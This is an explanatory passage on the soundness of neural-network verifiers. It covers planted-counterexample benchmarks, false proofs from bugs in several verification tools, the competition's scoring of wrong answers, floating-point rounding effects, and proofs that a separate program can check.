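Ordinary programming errors can also produce false proofs. In the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every property in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no participant could find a counterexample to any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

A single input on which the network failed would have refuted the claimed proof for any of these properties. Such an input is hard to find when attacks can't find one, so Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) plant the counterexamples themselves in *SoundnessBench*.

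For each region, they chose a random input near the edge and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin, while also training it to resist PGD attacks in the region. These two aims conflict, and training against only the newest attack on each image produced no hidden counterexamples in their tests, so they trained against all the attacks from the last 300 rounds. Afterwards they discarded any region where AutoAttack or a much stronger PGD attack, with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps from each, found a counterexample.

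The benchmark's 26 small networks have 10 to 75 inputs each, and 206 of the 260 counterexamples planted in them survived. The benchmark also has 260 regions without planted counterexamples, so a tool's developers can't assume that every property is false. The planted points are hard to find because they lie in tiny pockets. On one network, the nearest correctly classified input was 0.00026 away on average, in a region with a radius of 0.5.

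Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers and found false proofs from three:

- **α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT** "proved" false properties of networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of an image with its average. Their shared library, auto_LiRPA, assumed that the window always moves by its own width, and gave wrong bounds when it didn't. The developers have since fixed this.
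- **The 2023 version of Marabou** "proved" 19 of 20 false properties of vision transformers, and all ten on a network with another smooth activation function, tanh. Its developers suspect the connection to an external solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

PyRAT, the fourth tool, made no errors on the networks it supported. Comparing tools with each other can miss errors like the pooling one, because α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT could agree on a false answer when both relied on the same faulty code.

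Passing the benchmark is only weak evidence of soundness. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see how large an error had to be before the benchmark detected it. In one test, they made the tools randomly skip some of the cases created by branching. On the four networks they tried, neither tool "proved" a false property until it was skipping at least 38% of the cases. In another test, they shrank the region and the hidden units' bounds, and the benchmark revealed no error until the reduction reached 26%. The benchmark reveals a bug only if the bug leads the verifier to complete a false proof, so it can miss a bug when the verifier runs out of time first.

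The SAT ReLU benchmark can also reveal a tool that rejects true properties. Half of its 100 properties are true and half are false, and the answers are known in advance because each network encodes a logical formula that its designer knows to be satisfiable or unsatisfiable.

ACT, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, compares its bounds with the values computed when it runs the network on sampled inputs. Suppose a bug made a verifier report that v₁ never exceeds 20 on the toy network. Running the network at (2, 1.5), where v₁ is 22, would expose the error even if the final verdict were right.

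### How the competition treats wrong answers

In the verification competition, a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. When tools disagree, a tool that reports a counterexample must submit the input that proves it, and the organisers run the network on that input. If the counterexample is valid, the tools that reported a proof lose points.

Rounding complicates this check. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that came within a small tolerance of violating the property, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. For example, the property f > −33.00005 is true on the toy network, whose minimum is −33. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the input (2, 1.5) would count as a counterexample, because its output of −33 is only 0.00005 above the bound.

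Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for 2026. A counterexample's input must lie exactly inside the region, and the organisers compute its output with a fixed version of the software on an ordinary processor. The counterexample counts against other tools only if this output violates the property with no tolerance. If the output comes within 0.0001 of violating the property, the tool that submitted the counterexample gets full points, but tools that proved the property keep theirs. The organisers acknowledge that their reference calculation also rounds numbers, so the verdict on borderline cases depends partly on their choice of software.

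Tools can also prove the wrong property by misreading the file that describes it. The competition's original file format had no precise grammar, and the programs that each team wrote to read it differed in subtle ways. A new version, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made programs for reading the files.

The 2026 results list eight tools with at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such answer, NeuralSAT had 94, and a new tool called Agate had 955. Not all of these are false proofs, since Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples.

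The scoring also can't detect a false proof unless someone finds a counterexample, and it gives full credit for a correct answer reached by unsound reasoning. SobolBox, another entrant, runs the network on well-spread sample points, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if those outputs satisfy it. Its developer describes these proofs as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition credited it with 204 proofs and counted only two of its answers as incorrect.

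### Rounding outwards

A verifier can allow for rounding by rounding its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up. On the three-digit machine, adding 100 and 0.4 this way gives the interval [100, 101], and subtracting 100 gives [0, 1]. The last interval contains both the exact sum, 0.4, and the 0 that the machine produces when it adds the numbers in that order.

But outward rounding accounts only for the order of operations the verifier uses. If the verifier adds 100 and −100 first, every step is exact and the interval is [0.4, 0.4]. A deployed network that used the other order would output 0, which is outside the interval. Szász and colleagues prove that this can happen to interval methods at any standard precision, and that similar problems affect zonotopes and linear bounds. They suspect that finding the order with the lowest or highest result is NP-hard.

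A textbook bound from numerical analysis covers every order at once. If a machine adds n numbers, the total rounding error is at most roughly

(n − 1) · u · Σ|xᵢ|

where u is the largest relative error of one addition. On the three-digit machine, u is 0.005, and the formula allows an error of about 2, so the interval becomes [−1.6, 2.4]. It is sound for all orders but very loose, because the large numbers count in full even though they cancel. It also requires a known precision, and it doesn't cover methods such as Winograd convolution, which do more than reorder a sum.

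Alternatively, the manufacturer can fix the precision and the order of operations on the deployed machine and have the verifier follow them exactly. The manufacturer then gives up some ways of speeding up the network and may need a new proof after changing the hardware or a library. Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers state which implementations their results cover. They also reject verifying a slightly larger region, say with ε = 0.1, and claiming robustness only for ε = 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the verifier's error is smaller than the difference.

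Using exact arithmetic in the verifier would rule out rounding errors in the proof, but would probably make the verifier much slower. The proof would still be about the mathematical network, and would apply to the deployed network only if that network used exact arithmetic too. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that did.

### Fixed-point networks

A fixed-point network stores every value as a whole multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 0.1, the numbers in the example become 1,000, 4 and −1,000 steps, which add up to 4 steps in any order. Additions are exact as long as no sum exceeds the largest number the machine can store. Multiplications may still need rounding, but the verifier can bound that error or model it exactly.

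Developers of a quantised network have to choose a step small enough to preserve accuracy and a range large enough to prevent overflow. When Jia and Rinard wrote, researchers had studied robust training and verification much less for quantised networks than for ordinary ones. Sound and complete verifiers do exist for binarised networks, the extreme case, in which weights and activations can take only two values.

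### Proofs that another program can check

Bugs in the verifier need a different remedy. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A verifier could make its proofs checkable too by recording each step of its reasoning for a separate, much simpler program to check.

The branch-and-bound proof of f > −40 on the toy network shows why checking is easier than searching. For the case where h₂ is off, the verifier might have tried hundreds of values for the multiplier β before finding 7/8. The checker needs only that one number. It confirms that the resulting bound, −9.625x₁ − 17.5, follows from the network's weights and never falls below −36.75 on the square. It does the same for the other two cases, then confirms that the three cases cover every possibility. It can do all this with exact fractions, and bugs in the search that found β don't affect the check.

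Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, describe two drawbacks of having a verifier produce proofs. The proofs take up a lot of memory, because each split adds to the record and there can be exponentially many splits. The verifier also becomes slower, because it must turn off any optimisation whose steps it can't record.

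One proposal for reducing both burdens is to prove the property on a smaller network that over-approximates the original. The verifier removes some units and adds an interval to the next layer that covers everything those units could have contributed. The complete proof has two parts, one showing that the smaller network has the property and the other showing that it covers all the original network's behaviour.

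On the toy network, for instance, we can remove h₂ and allow any value from 0 to 18 in its place. For the first part of the proof, the smaller network's output is never below −6h₁, and h₁ is at most 7, so the output is at least −42. For the second part, the earlier interval calculation proves that h₂ always stays between 0 and 18. Together, the two parts prove f > −45 for the original network, but not f > −40, so to prove that, the verifier would have to put h₂ back and try again.

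Elboher and colleagues first run an ordinary verifier on the smaller network and produce a proof only if verification succeeds, to avoid wasted work. Their design combines Marabou, which can already record proofs, with CORA, which merges units that have similar bounds. They expect the smaller networks to give shorter proofs, but they describe the work as preliminary and leave the evaluation for later.

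A checked proof is still about the mathematical network, so it would not by itself have prevented the failures caused by the order of additions. But checking the proof would catch errors like the one in auto_LiRPA, as long as the checker didn't use the same code. Ladner and colleagues list requiring such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Under that rule, SobolBox would get no credit for its 204 "proofs", even if all those properties are true.
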